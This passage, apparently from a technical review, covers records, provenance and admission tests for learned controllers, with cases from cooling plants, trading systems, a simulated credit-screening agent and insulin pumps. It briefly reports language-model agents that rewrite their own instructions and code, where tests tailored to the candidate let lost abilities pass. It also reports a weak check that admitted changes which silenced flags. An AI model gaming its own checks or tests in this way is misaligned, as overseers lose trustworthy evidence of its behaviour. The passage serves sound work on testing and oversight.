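If the logging software writes 25.9 when the sensor reads 27, the chain, signature and timestamp will all preserve the false 25.9. Liu also accepts that hashing and replay cannot prove that the recorder logged the run accurately. Confidence in the recorder has to come from how people set it up and who can interfere with it.

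Software developers address a similar problem with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded scheme for provenance, the record of how a piece of software was built. Its Build track has three levels above zero. At Level 1 the record exists, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a forger has to attack the service or get around the check on the record. At Level 3 the service also prevents one build from influencing another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the developer wrote. A separate track covers the history of the source code.

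The same separation makes sense for learned controllers. A training job should not have access to the key that signs its own record, and the team that a violation would embarrass should not control the only temperature log. A second thermometer with its own log would be a useful check on the first. But even perfect provenance only describes how a policy was produced, so a policy that overheats the building every afternoon could still have a Level 3 record.

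### Intact logs of bad policies

Liu's experiments show that an intact log reveals little about a policy's quality. Liu trained eight small neural networks with different random seeds on each of two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the best possible score is 500. In Acrobot, the policy must swing up a jointed pendulum, and a score of −500 means it ran out of time before succeeding.

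Every hash chain was valid and every replayed step matched its record, even for policies that performed badly. On CartPole, four policies scored 500, while the worst averaged 131. On Acrobot, all eight policies failed completely when the software always took the most probable action, each scoring −500.

Liu therefore splits auditability into six properties and tests each one separately. These are the CartPole results:

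| Property | What Liu tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the chain is valid and replay matches exactly | Passed |
| Lossless coding | Whether the compressed trace expands to the original | Passed |
| Rule coverage | Share of new steps to which a policy's extracted rules apply | 48% on average |
| Behavioural agreement | Share of new states in which two policies choose the same action | 51.4% for one pair |
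| Composition quality | Score of a policy that combines all eight sets of rules | 206, against an average of 331 for the separate policies |
| Value-model reliability | Whether predictions of future reward are good enough to choose actions | A policy that used them scored 9 |

The fourth result matters most for comparing two versions. Liu divided each of CartPole's four measurements into four ranges, making 256 cells, and extracted simple rules from the training logs. A rule such as "in this cell, push left" counted if the policy had pushed left there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits to the cell. The overlap between two policies is the number of rules they share divided by the number of distinct rules across both. It averaged 0.56 over all 28 pairs.

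Liu measured agreement on only one of those pairs, whose overlap was 0.58. The two sets of rules shared 77 cells and gave the same action in all of them. But on 10,000 new states, half from each policy's own runs, the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about chance for two actions. In the states that the second policy visited, the first pushed in one direction 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the second split almost evenly between left and right. The reverse happened in the states that the first policy visited.

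This is a striking counterexample, but it doesn't show how often matching rules mislead. The pair was a policy that scored 500 and the worst of the eight, so two good policies might agree far more. The cells are also coarse, so two policies can share a rule for a cell but differ in many of the states inside it. Agreement may also have been low because the rules came from logs of the whole training process, while the weights were changing, and the agreement test used the final weights. The study covers only eight seeds, two toy tasks and one combination of hardware and software.

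To check that a new version behaves like the old one, a reviewer should require both to be run on the same test cases, as in an admission test. Similar-looking rules don't prove that the two versions behave alike.

### Replaying, rerunning and retraining

People often call a record "reproducible" without saying which part of the work somebody can repeat. Three checks are possible, and small differences in computer arithmetic affect each differently.

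These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and a graphics processor splits a sum of thousands of terms into parts that it adds in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the library version and sometimes the timing of the run.

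Replaying a trace means putting the recorded actions back into the simulator from the same starting point, without running the policy, and comparing the results with the record. Liu required every number to match exactly at 32-bit precision, and all 1,122,403 replayed CartPole steps and 1,742,570 Acrobot steps passed. Liu did not test replay on different hardware, where rounding could make a genuine trace fail. Engineers at a real cooling plant cannot repeat an afternoon's weather, so they can replay the trace only in an approximate model. They can still recalculate the margins and the filter's corrections from the logged readings.

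Rerunning a policy means loading the saved weights, giving the policy the recorded observations and comparing its proposed actions with those in the log. This works for a real plant and is the most direct check that the named version produced the log. The trace has to contain everything the policy used, including any random draws and, for policies like those of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the current multipliers. Rounding usually has a negligible effect on a proposed temperature, but it can matter more for a controller like Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which picked the best of 100,000 candidates. If two candidates are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen and produce quite different settings. The log should therefore include the winning candidate's score, so that an investigator can tell a near-tie from a real mismatch.

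Repeating the training means starting again from the data, code and seeds to see whether the same policy comes out. Rounding can matter most here, because each update builds on the last and a tiny early difference can grow. That difference can also change which actions the policy tries, and so the data it learns from. Exact repetition is possible in simple cases. Liu trained each policy twice with the same seed, once with the rule-extracting software running alongside, and the two sets of weights were identical to the last byte. These were small networks on a single computing setup, so the result doesn't measure the effect of changing hardware.

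CartPole scores ranged from 131 to 500 when the seed changed, so a failed attempt to reproduce the weights does not prove that the developer lied about the training. For the same reason, a plant should never discard old weights on the assumption that it can train them again. If the cooling plant retrains daily and keeps only the code, data and seeds, it may be unable to recover the policy that ran on 14 July.

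Developers can make all three checks more reliable. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) recommends recording the random seeds for every library, the package versions, the operating system and the hardware, and turning on deterministic settings in the library that runs neural networks on graphics processors. These settings can slow a program, but that matters little when a controller acts every five minutes.

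### Explanation records in a trading system

An operator with a complete trace may still not know why the plant ran at 6 degrees when the policy had proposed 4. Zhang's design for a learned trading controller includes a record that explains such differences. The policy proposes trades to offset the risk in a portfolio of options. A safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find a trade that is close to the proposed one and within limits on borrowing, trade size and other quantities.

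At every step, the software logs which limits constrained the trade, which was tightest and how much of the permitted change in trade size the controller used. It also logs the solver's status, its running time and the total slack, which is how much the solver had to relax the limits because it could not satisfy them all. Slack is the most important number in the log because Zhang's proof that the controller stays within its limits applies only when slack is zero.

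Whenever the filter changes a trade, the software writes an additional explanation record. It contains the names of the limits involved, the tightest limit with its slack and multiplier, the distance between the proposed and executed trades, and a sentence in plain language. The solver computes this multiplier afresh at each step instead of reusing one from training, and it measures how strongly the limit constrained that trade. Each record has a timestamp and a hash, and internal auditors can read but not edit it.

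A similar record for the cooling plant might read: "14 July, 15:05. Proposed chilled-water setting 4 °C, executed 6 °C. Limit applied: minimum setting of 6 °C. Slack 0. Manifest c83e."

Zhang also specifies who must respond. If the filter changes a trade with zero slack, the software only logs it. If the slack is positive, risk or compliance staff must find the cause within a day. If the solver fails, a fallback takes over and staff have four hours to find the cause. The thresholds are examples, and a cooling plant would need its own.

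The step-by-step log includes the steps on which the filter changed nothing, but the explanations cover only the filter's corrections. An auditor can learn from them that a borrowing limit reduced a trade, but not why the policy proposed such a large trade. Zhang's manifest lists configurations, outputs and the code commit but no hash of the weights, which a controller that retrains would need. The experiments used synthetic markets, and Zhang did not test whether auditors find problems faster with these records.

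### Secrecy, privacy and storage

Vendors may object that a full bundle would reveal their trade secrets, since anyone with the weights can copy the controller. As a compromise, the vendor can publish a hash of the weights now, keep the file private and give it to an investigator after an incident, who can use the hash to check that it is the same file. Hu and colleagues partly follow this approach with an evidence bundle that leaves out the weights but includes the configuration, the code commit, selected results and a hash for checking the replay. Outsiders cannot rerun the policy without the weights, so somebody independent should still have access to them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the limits, the test results and the name of the approver, because a competitor could not rebuild the controller from them.

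Hashing alone does not hide a secret that has few possible values. If a confidential limit is a whole number of degrees between 20 and 40, anyone can hash all 21 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the vendor has to add a long random string to the limit before hashing it, and later reveal both.

Privacy is a more serious objection for controllers that deal with people. An insulin pump's trace is a medical record, and even a cooling plant's log may show when an office is empty. Hu and colleagues leave user names and computer names out of their bundle. An approval can contain a staff number instead of a name, with the list of names kept elsewhere, as long as an investigator can get that list.

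Removing one person's data from a hash chain breaks the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing personal data in a separate file and putting only a hash in the chain, computed from the data and a random string. They can later delete the file and the string without breaking the chain. Nobody can then check what the deleted data contained, so the plant has to decide how long investigators might need the data, subject to any period the law sets.

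Run records for slow processes take little storage. Logging the cooling controller's 50 measurements along with its proposed and executed settings produces 21,312 numbers a day, or about 62 megabytes a year at 8 bytes each. Saving a 10-megabyte set of weights every day would add under 4 gigabytes a year. Ordinary compression also saves space, and reduced Liu's CartPole traces from 61.3 to 12.3 megabytes.

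Storing all 100,000 candidates at every step would take about a terabyte a year. The plant could instead save the random seed and regenerate the candidates when needed, but this works only if the software produces the same candidates again.

Fast robots with cameras produce far more data. Ma and colleagues' software for training drones keeps recent measurements in a rolling buffer and writes them to disk when a monitor halts the run. The same approach could work in operation, but if the monitor fails to detect a violation, the buffer overwrites the evidence. A robot's owner should therefore also keep a small permanent log of actions, margins and filter interventions, and save full recordings at random times.

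## Testing a changed policy before it replaces the old one

An admission test is the recorded test that a changed version must pass before it replaces the one in use. A changed version can have a better average score and still fail in cases that the old version handled well, so comparing averages is not enough.

### Cases that an update breaks

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, meaning images that the old model classified correctly and its replacement got wrong. The study compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would correct errors on 5.2% of the images and introduce errors on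 another 5.2%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Even replacing a much weaker, older network with this one introduced errors on 3% of the images.

One way to reduce negative flips is to penalise the new network during training for departing from the old network's outputs, especially on images the old one classified correctly. In one test, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

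Later researchers found the same problem in language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) changed the model that graded search results but kept its instructions the same. One update raised exact agreement with human graders from 46.8% to 54.1% on one of two datasets. Yet across both datasets, the new model wrongly graded 5.7% of the results that the old one had graded correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which answers an update would break, using measures such as the new model's confidence. No measure worked best across all tasks and updates, so a reviewer still has to run the new model on the test cases.

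An update can also make a correct result more fragile, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out for classifiers. In a cooling plant, two versions of a controller might both keep a room at 25 degrees in the standard test, but only the old one might do so when a sensor reading is slightly wrong. The test cases should therefore include small disturbances.

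### How much policies shift during training

In reinforcement learning, a policy can change substantially in one training step. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained agents to play Atari video games and recorded which action each agent rated highest in each state. In a typical run, one update to the weights changed that action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

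The changes continued at about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped improving. Most were not swaps between equivalent actions, although churn was lower when the gap between the best and second-best action was larger. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may help agents explore during training. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) later showed that changes in predicted values and changes in the policy each cause more of the other, and proposed a way to reduce both.

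If a cooling controller made 288 decisions a day and had 5% churn, one more training update would change about 14 of them. The 5% figure comes from Atari and may not apply to such a controller, but test results for one checkpoint may not hold even for the next.

### What counts as a change

Each of these changes, not just new weights, is a reason to repeat a test, because on its own it can alter the controller's behaviour or make old test results misleading.

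| What changes | What can go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Actions change in conditions that the retraining did not target | Old and new versions on the whole set of cases |
| Limits | A temperature that used to comply becomes a violation | Stored cases, scored again under the new limit |
| Sensors | A new thermometer reads 0.5 degrees lower and shifts the policy's inputs | The policy with the new sensor's readings and errors |
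| Safety filter | The same proposal leads to a different executed action | The policy with the new filter on, and with it off |
| Simulator | Old test results came from a less accurate model of the plant | Both versions in the new simulator |
| Operating range | A new wing or hotter weather takes the policy beyond its training data | Cases from the new conditions |
| Supplier's hosted model | The supplier changes the model while the plant's own files stay the same | A fixed set of cases, at every announced update and on a schedule |

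After a simulator update, a new test failure may come from the simulator rather than the policy. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes running the same tests on both revisions of a learned simulator, under several configurations. If a test passes under fewer configurations on the new revision than on the old one, engineers have a reason to investigate, but not proof of a fault.

Hand-written patches can also stop working when the policy changes. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (2023) describes emergency fixes that apply only when the policy produces certain outputs. A later update can change those outputs, disabling the fix and bringing back the old fault, so the system's engineers repeat their checks after every update.

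### An admission test in simulation

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) measures how well an admission test works for simulated credit-screening agents. For each alert about an applicant, an agent either flags the case or clears it. Each run contained 23,000 alerts, and 70% of the way through, the regulator's interpretation of the rules changed. The new interpretation raised an ownership threshold, removed some grounds for a flag, or changed how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. Each change made the old agent flag too many applicants. There were 90 runs, covering three kinds of change at three severities with ten random seeds each.

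Software then proposed changes to the agent, and each candidate had to pass two conditions on past cases. Let b be the number of cases that the candidate fixes, c the number it breaks and n the number of cases in the comparison. The first condition requires a statistically significant improvement:

(b − c)/n − 1.96 × √((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³) > 0

The second allows the candidate to break at most 0.5% of the cases that the present version gets right.

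Suppose the present version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, and a candidate fixes 40 errors but introduces 20 new ones. The candidate's improvement is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.0077, so the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 0.02 − 1.96 × 0.0077, or about 0.5 points. The improvement is statistically significant, but the candidate fails the test because it breaks 20 of the 900 cases that the present version gets right (2.2%), and the test allows at most four.

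The first condition is a paired comparison, in which both versions face the same cases. If the engineers treated the 90% and 92% accuracy figures as coming from separate samples, the uncertainty would be about ±2.5 points and the improvement could be due to chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only the cases where the versions disagree show which one is better. This approach let them detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

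Akhtyamov's first condition counts only the kind of error that prompted the proposal, so the second has to catch other kinds. One candidate stopped treating official listings as grounds for a flag. Among the 4,561 cases the agent should have cleared, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so it easily passed the first condition. But it got 864 of the 6,696 cases the agent had handled correctly wrong, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged.

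The table compares the full test with two weaker versions. A harmful change is one that increased errors on the half of the past cases that the test never used.

| Check before release | Candidates | Admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions, past cases labelled under the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Both conditions, past cases labelled under the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
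| Fewer visible errors in recent cases | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |

The check on recent errors failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. They saw all the false alarms but few of the cases that should have been flagged but weren't, so a candidate that flagged fewer people looked better. In one group of ten runs, the final agents had the same false-alarm rate as the correct rule, about 2%, but missed 79.7% of the cases they should have flagged. Similarly, if staff at a cooling plant investigated every alarm but rarely checked the temperature at other times, any change that silenced alarms would look like an improvement.

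The stale labels caused the opposite failure. Under the old rule, a correct adaptation looks like a series of new errors, so the test rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one, which it rejected 470 times. Someone has to write the new rule in a form that software can apply to past cases. Likewise, if a building's owner lowers a temperature limit from 26 to 25 degrees, engineers must rescore the stored test cases before they compare controllers.

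Even with current labels, the test blocked some correct changes. At the highest severity of the ownership-calculation change, it rejected the correct replacement 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. The simulation randomly reversed 2% of answers, using the same reversals for every version. Where the old rule was wrong and the correct rule was right, a reversal made the old rule's answer right and the correct rule's answer wrong, and the test counted this as a broken case. These cases alone exceed the 0.5% tolerance once the correct rule changes about a fifth of the answers. Raising the tolerance to 1% let the agent recover in all ten runs and admitted no harmful changes.

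Akhtyamov simulated the agent with a fixed rule that made random errors, and used a random search to propose changes. The study used no language model, and the search options included the correct replacement. The two halves of the past cases came from the same stream and used the same labelling rule, so a change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The zero harmful admissions are therefore weak evidence that the test is safe. The comparison with the check on recent errors is more convincing, although the size of the difference depends on the assumed 5% review rate.

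### Choosing the cases and the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.5% treats all cases alike, but in a cooling plant, four slightly warm offices may be acceptable while one overheated server room may not be. The owner should therefore also list cases that no new version may fail.

Luck can help a candidate pass, just as it can help a training run come out best of ten. If 100 candidates are no better than the present version and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the first condition is about 92%. The winner therefore needs a second test on new cases.

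The developer should also settle on the test cases before seeing the candidate and not change them afterwards. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, studied language-model agents that rewrite their own saved instructions and code. Their software builds tests from an agent's past successes and failures, then accepts an edit, returns it for repair or keeps the old version. When the tests stayed the same during repairs, 9% of the accepted versions had lost an earlier ability, compared with 24% when the tests were written to suit the candidate. They also prove that, if the tests are reliable, an update's average loss on old tasks cannot exceed the share of those tasks that the tests don't cover. Their tests covered an estimated 71% to 89%, so an update could pass and still lose up to 11 to 29 percentage points.

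### Whether reviewers can approve new weights

Akhtyamov argues that regulated firms should let a system change only its harness, meaning the instructions, tool rules and components around a fixed model. An edit to the harness has a name, a cause and a test, and engineers can undo it. Akhtyamov thinks a weight update has none of these properties, because it is continuous and nobody can split it into named changes.

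This is true of the individual weights, but a reviewer does not have to approve them one by one. Engineers can stop training, save the weights as a frozen checkpoint and record why they retrained, which tests the checkpoint passed, who approved it and which version to restore if it fails. Akhtyamov's own admission test needs only the answers of the old and new versions, so it would work equally well for two sets of weights.

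Researchers already use tests of this kind to decide whether to accept new weights. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new driving policy replaces the current one only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. Tran's *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) checks each proposed weight update against risk limits set by an authorised person and keeps the approved weights if the check fails.

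An edit that is easy to read can also have unexpected effects. Yi and colleagues describe an edit that replaced a component for ranking search results and accidentally dropped a step that removed duplicates. The final answers still matched whenever the input had no duplicates, so a test of the answers alone could miss the fault, but a test that checked the intermediate steps caught it.

Harness edits have the advantage that a reviewer can approve one and refuse another, whereas a checkpoint usually has to be accepted or rejected whole. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates moving parts of one language-model version into another to restore a lost ability, but this assumes that each task depends mainly on a small set of layers. If a learned controller's skill lies in its weights, banning weight updates would rule out most improvement. Frozen checkpoints with thorough admission tests are more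 practical for such a controller, even though reviewers cannot read the changes.

### Replay and off-policy evaluation

Engineers can give a new policy the observations from an old log and list the decisions it would have made differently. This is safe and takes little effort, but the log does not contain the results of those different decisions. If the old policy set the chilled water to 6 degrees and the new one would have chosen 8, the logged room temperature resulted from 6. Every later observation in the log also follows from the old policy's choice.

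Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new policy's results from the old policy's log. The basic method, called importance sampling, gives more weight to logged sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

N is the number of logged sequences, and Rᵢ is the total reward of sequence i. To get wᵢ, the software divides the new policy's probability of each logged action in sequence i by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios together.

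Suppose the old policy chose 6 degrees 90% of the time and 7 degrees 10% of the time, and the new policy always chooses 7. For single decisions, about 100 of 1,000 log entries match the new policy, and each gets a weight of 10. For sequences of three decisions, only about one of 1,000 logged sequences matches, and it gets a weight of 1,000. The estimate then depends entirely on what happened in that one sequence. The effective sample size, which measures this problem, is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², or 1 here.

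In medical data, the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of patients. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 for a policy tested on 500 patients. One patient carried about two thirds of the total weight. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of 0.21% of 44,894 stroke patients, or about 94 people.

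Rhee therefore used another method, which trains a model to predict future reward under the new policy. With one version of the reward, the new policy appeared significantly better than the doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002). But the reward partly reflected how ill the patients had been on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer significant (p = 0.291). An energy estimate for a cooling plant could be wrong in a similar way if the old policy had used certain settings mainly on mild days.

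Importance sampling fails completely if the old policy never took the new policy's action, because the log contains no data on that action. Many installed controllers always choose the same action in the same state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators "fail drastically" in this situation. Operators can prepare for later evaluations by occasionally varying a plant's settings within safe limits and logging the probability of each choice. However, *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance constraints often rule out such variation in advertising auctions.

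The log must also keep the details that determine how the policies act. Suppose the new policy chooses 7 degrees only when it is above 35 degrees outside, but the log records the weather only as "hot" or "mild". Nobody can tell which "hot" entries were above 35 degrees. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove when such merged records make an estimate impossible and stress that more of the same data cannot help.

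When the estimate is uncertain, a cautious rule is to replace the current policy only if the lower confidence bound on the new policy's value is higher than the current policy's value. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tests this rule and finds that, with importance sampling alone, it could not accept policies that differed too much from the old one. Combining importance sampling with a predictive model led to larger improvements. Even a precise estimate covers only average performance, so engineers still need the case-by-case comparison.

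### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version receives live measurements and proposes actions, but the old version stays in control. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) calls this step silent deployment and places it between tests on past data and limited use under supervision. Shadow running can expose missing readings, slow computation and proposals that the safety filter would block. It shares the main weakness of replay, which is that the old version still determines which states the plant reaches.

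Supervisors can see the effects of the new version's actions only by giving it control somewhere. A staged release limits the possible damage by starting with one building, or with mild weather and an operator on site. A short trial proves little, though, because a version that breaks a limit on 5% of days has about a 49% chance of getting through two weeks without a violation.

A rollback returns control to an earlier version. *BetaMem* (2026), which updates the rules a robot uses to decide what to remember, publishes a new version only after replay and a small staged trial. It keeps the previous version, a record of the change and the information needed to undo it. Plant staff should also write down before the release what will trigger a rollback, such as any violation in the server room or twice the usual number of filter interventions. Otherwise, they may argue about whether a problem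 is serious enough to justify a rollback while the plant continues to overheat.

When engineers restore the old version, it has to start from whatever state the new version left the plant in. If the new version has let the building get too warm, that state may never have occurred in the old version's training. Engineers should include such handovers in the admission test. They should also check that the old version still meets the current limits, since a policy approved under a 26-degree limit may not be safe to restore after the limit has dropped to 25.

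A rollback can also be partial. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that a new language model seemed most likely to get wrong back to the old model. This repaired some broken answers but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. For a cooling plant, dividing control by outdoor temperature would be easier to test. The old version would run the plant on hot days until the new one had been shown to work in simulations of those days.

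## Records and safeguards in deployed controllers

The cooling experiments of Luo and colleagues are among the best-documented cases of a learned controller running a real plant. Researchers from DeepMind and Google ran them with Trane, which supplies building-management systems and provided the conventional controllers. The researchers describe the limits, the fallback and the test for new models in some detail, but say little about logs or what the operators saw.

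### Limits in two cooling plants

The software could guarantee that its actions met the 59 limits on settings, such as a maximum of 42 °F (5.6 °C) for one chiller's target temperature, but it could only predict whether they would meet the 24 limits on sensor readings. One of these might require the water in a pipe to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) for the next 15 minutes, and the water's temperature also depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

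Ten neural networks with different random starting weights made each prediction. For an upper limit u, the software kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. If the networks predict a peak of 44.5 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total is 44.8 and the action passes. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the total is 45.3 and the action fails. This keeps the plant further from its limits when the networks disagree, but it offers no protection when they all make the same mistake.

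A faulty thermometer can cause such a shared mistake. In one case, a chiller's internal thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the main thermometer, and the controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F there. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the controller did keep to the limit as written. But if the main thermometer was the faulty one, the water was really at 47 °F. The record should therefore include which sensor each limit refers to and when that sensor was last calibrated.

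Engineers used hand-written rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run, because the chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead.

Defining the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. The engineers also found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions that the limits prohibited for the learned one, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. They have not published a dated history of these changes, so outsiders cannot tell which limits applied on a given day.

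### Returning a cooling plant to conventional control

The conventional controller ran each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator switched AI control on. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no permitted action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The research team or Trane could also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

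This is a strong fallback because the conventional controller had already been running the plant. The automatic return happens only after a violation, so it can shorten the violation but not prevent it. The building-management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the system altered an action or how often control returned to the conventional controller, so readers cannot tell how much the learned controller depended on these safeguards.

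The paper reports how often each limit on sensor readings held, averaged over one of the two experiments, but not how large the violations were or how long they lasted. The learned controller kept to these limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. The analysis left out the two hours after each daily handover, which makes the comparison of energy use fairer but hides how each controller handled the change.

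### The test for new cooling models

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they checked new models against a few dozen known relationships by changing one setting at a time. For example, they knew from past data that running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when the building needs little cooling but saves energy when it needs a lot. They scaled the errors on these relationships to make them comparable, and the average became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The engineers accepted a larger ordinary prediction error if a model did better on this test.

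This was a sensible choice after ordinary prediction error had proved misleading, but it is weaker than a full admission test because it reduces all the relationships to one average and checks the networks' predictions rather than the whole controller's behaviour. Luo and colleagues do not say whether each day's retrained weights had to pass this check or only redesigned models did.

### The dispute over Google's data centres

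The experiments built on an earlier system for cooling Google's data centres, and researchers disagree about whether that system used reinforcement learning. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, say it did, and that a local control system verified each action before carrying it out. Rawat declines to count it as reinforcement learning until a public first-hand source shows that it was more than predictive control, which uses a model to forecast the effects of possible actions and picks the best.

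Luo and colleagues worked at the companies involved and call their own algorithm similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence for the first view. The difference between the two labels is also small. Like the data-centre controller, theirs forecasts the effects of possible actions and picks the best. They call it reinforcement learning partly because it learns each day from the results of its own decisions. A supervisor would need the same limits, logs and version history whichever label is right.

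### Insulin controllers and their required logs

Automated insulin dosing is the closest analogue that regulators have approved. A sensor measures glucose, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most of the approved controllers use dosing formulas that engineers designed, not learned ones. They are still a useful comparison because the software acts many times a day without anyone checking each dose, and its makers regularly change it.

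The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for this software in December 2019, when it classified a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the requirements to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The controller must store a record of critical events and keep it accessible for "an adequate period". The record must include at least these events:

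| Event | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Commands from the controller and the confirmations it receives | Whether the pump confirmed the dose |
| Malfunctions of the controller or a connected device | Whether a blocked pump or a failed sensor played a part |
| Alarms, alerts and acknowledgements | Whether the system gave a warning and anything acknowledged it |
| Connections made or lost | Whether the controller was working without current data |

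Recording both commands and confirmations is especially useful because it separates the doses the software sent from those the pump acknowledged. But the minimum list does not include the glucose reading behind each dose, the predicted glucose or the software version. From a log of only the listed events, a reviewer could tell that the pump confirmed a dose, but not why the software commanded it.

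The regulation also requires makers to show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns. Their tests must show that the system handles and logs critical events during the interruption, when a log is most likely to have gaps.

### The review of SmartAdjust

SmartAdjust is the dosing software in Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how it calculates an insulin dose every five minutes to bring glucose towards a target that the user chooses, originally between 110 and 150 mg/dL. The user gets an alert when glucose is low, when the software reaches its maximum insulin delivery or when a connected device is out of range.

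If the software receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode that delivers no more than the user's pre-programmed background dose. It returns to full automatic dosing when a valid glucose reading arrives. The user can also turn automatic dosing off. The automatic return makes sense for a device that people wear while they sleep, whereas a cooling plant can run on its conventional controller until somebody finds the fault.

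The FDA reports in its summary that testing showed the device records critical events with their times, including its state, user inputs and settings. The FDA does not say there how long the device keeps these records or whether each entry identifies the software version. Insulet did give the FDA a list of all software components with version information, which is part of what an artifact bundle should contain.

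In the main trial, 240 people used the system for 13 weeks, with automatic dosing active about 95% of the time. Three had severe hypoglycaemia, low blood sugar that required another person's help. One had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. Investigators judged the ketoacidosis possibly related to the device and the three cases of severe hypoglycaemia unrelated.

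The trial amounts to about 60 person-years of use, so three events give a rate of 5 per 100 person-years. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15. The trial also had no control group. The FDA approved the controller but concluded that the trial was too small to assess differences in the rates of such events, and said it would order a further study once the product was on the market.

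### Changing an approved insulin controller

Later changes went back to the FDA. Extending SmartAdjust to adults with type 2 diabetes required another clearance, documented in its own *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. In December 2025, FDA (2025) cleared a version called the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which added a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL and let users stay in automatic mode after acknowledging a certain alert. The second change deserves as much attention as the new target because it affects when control returns to the user.

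Insulet tested the new target of 100 mg/dL on simulated patients, compared their results with those of real users at 110 mg/dL, and found that the new target met the company's criteria for being no worse. According to Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, a listing of FDA submissions, the company used data from 32,332 users to check the simulation and to estimate the effect of the lower target. None of those users could have chosen 100 mg/dL on the approved system, so the company had to extrapolate. Because only the results at 100 mg/dL were simulated, any error in the simulation would directly affect the comparison.

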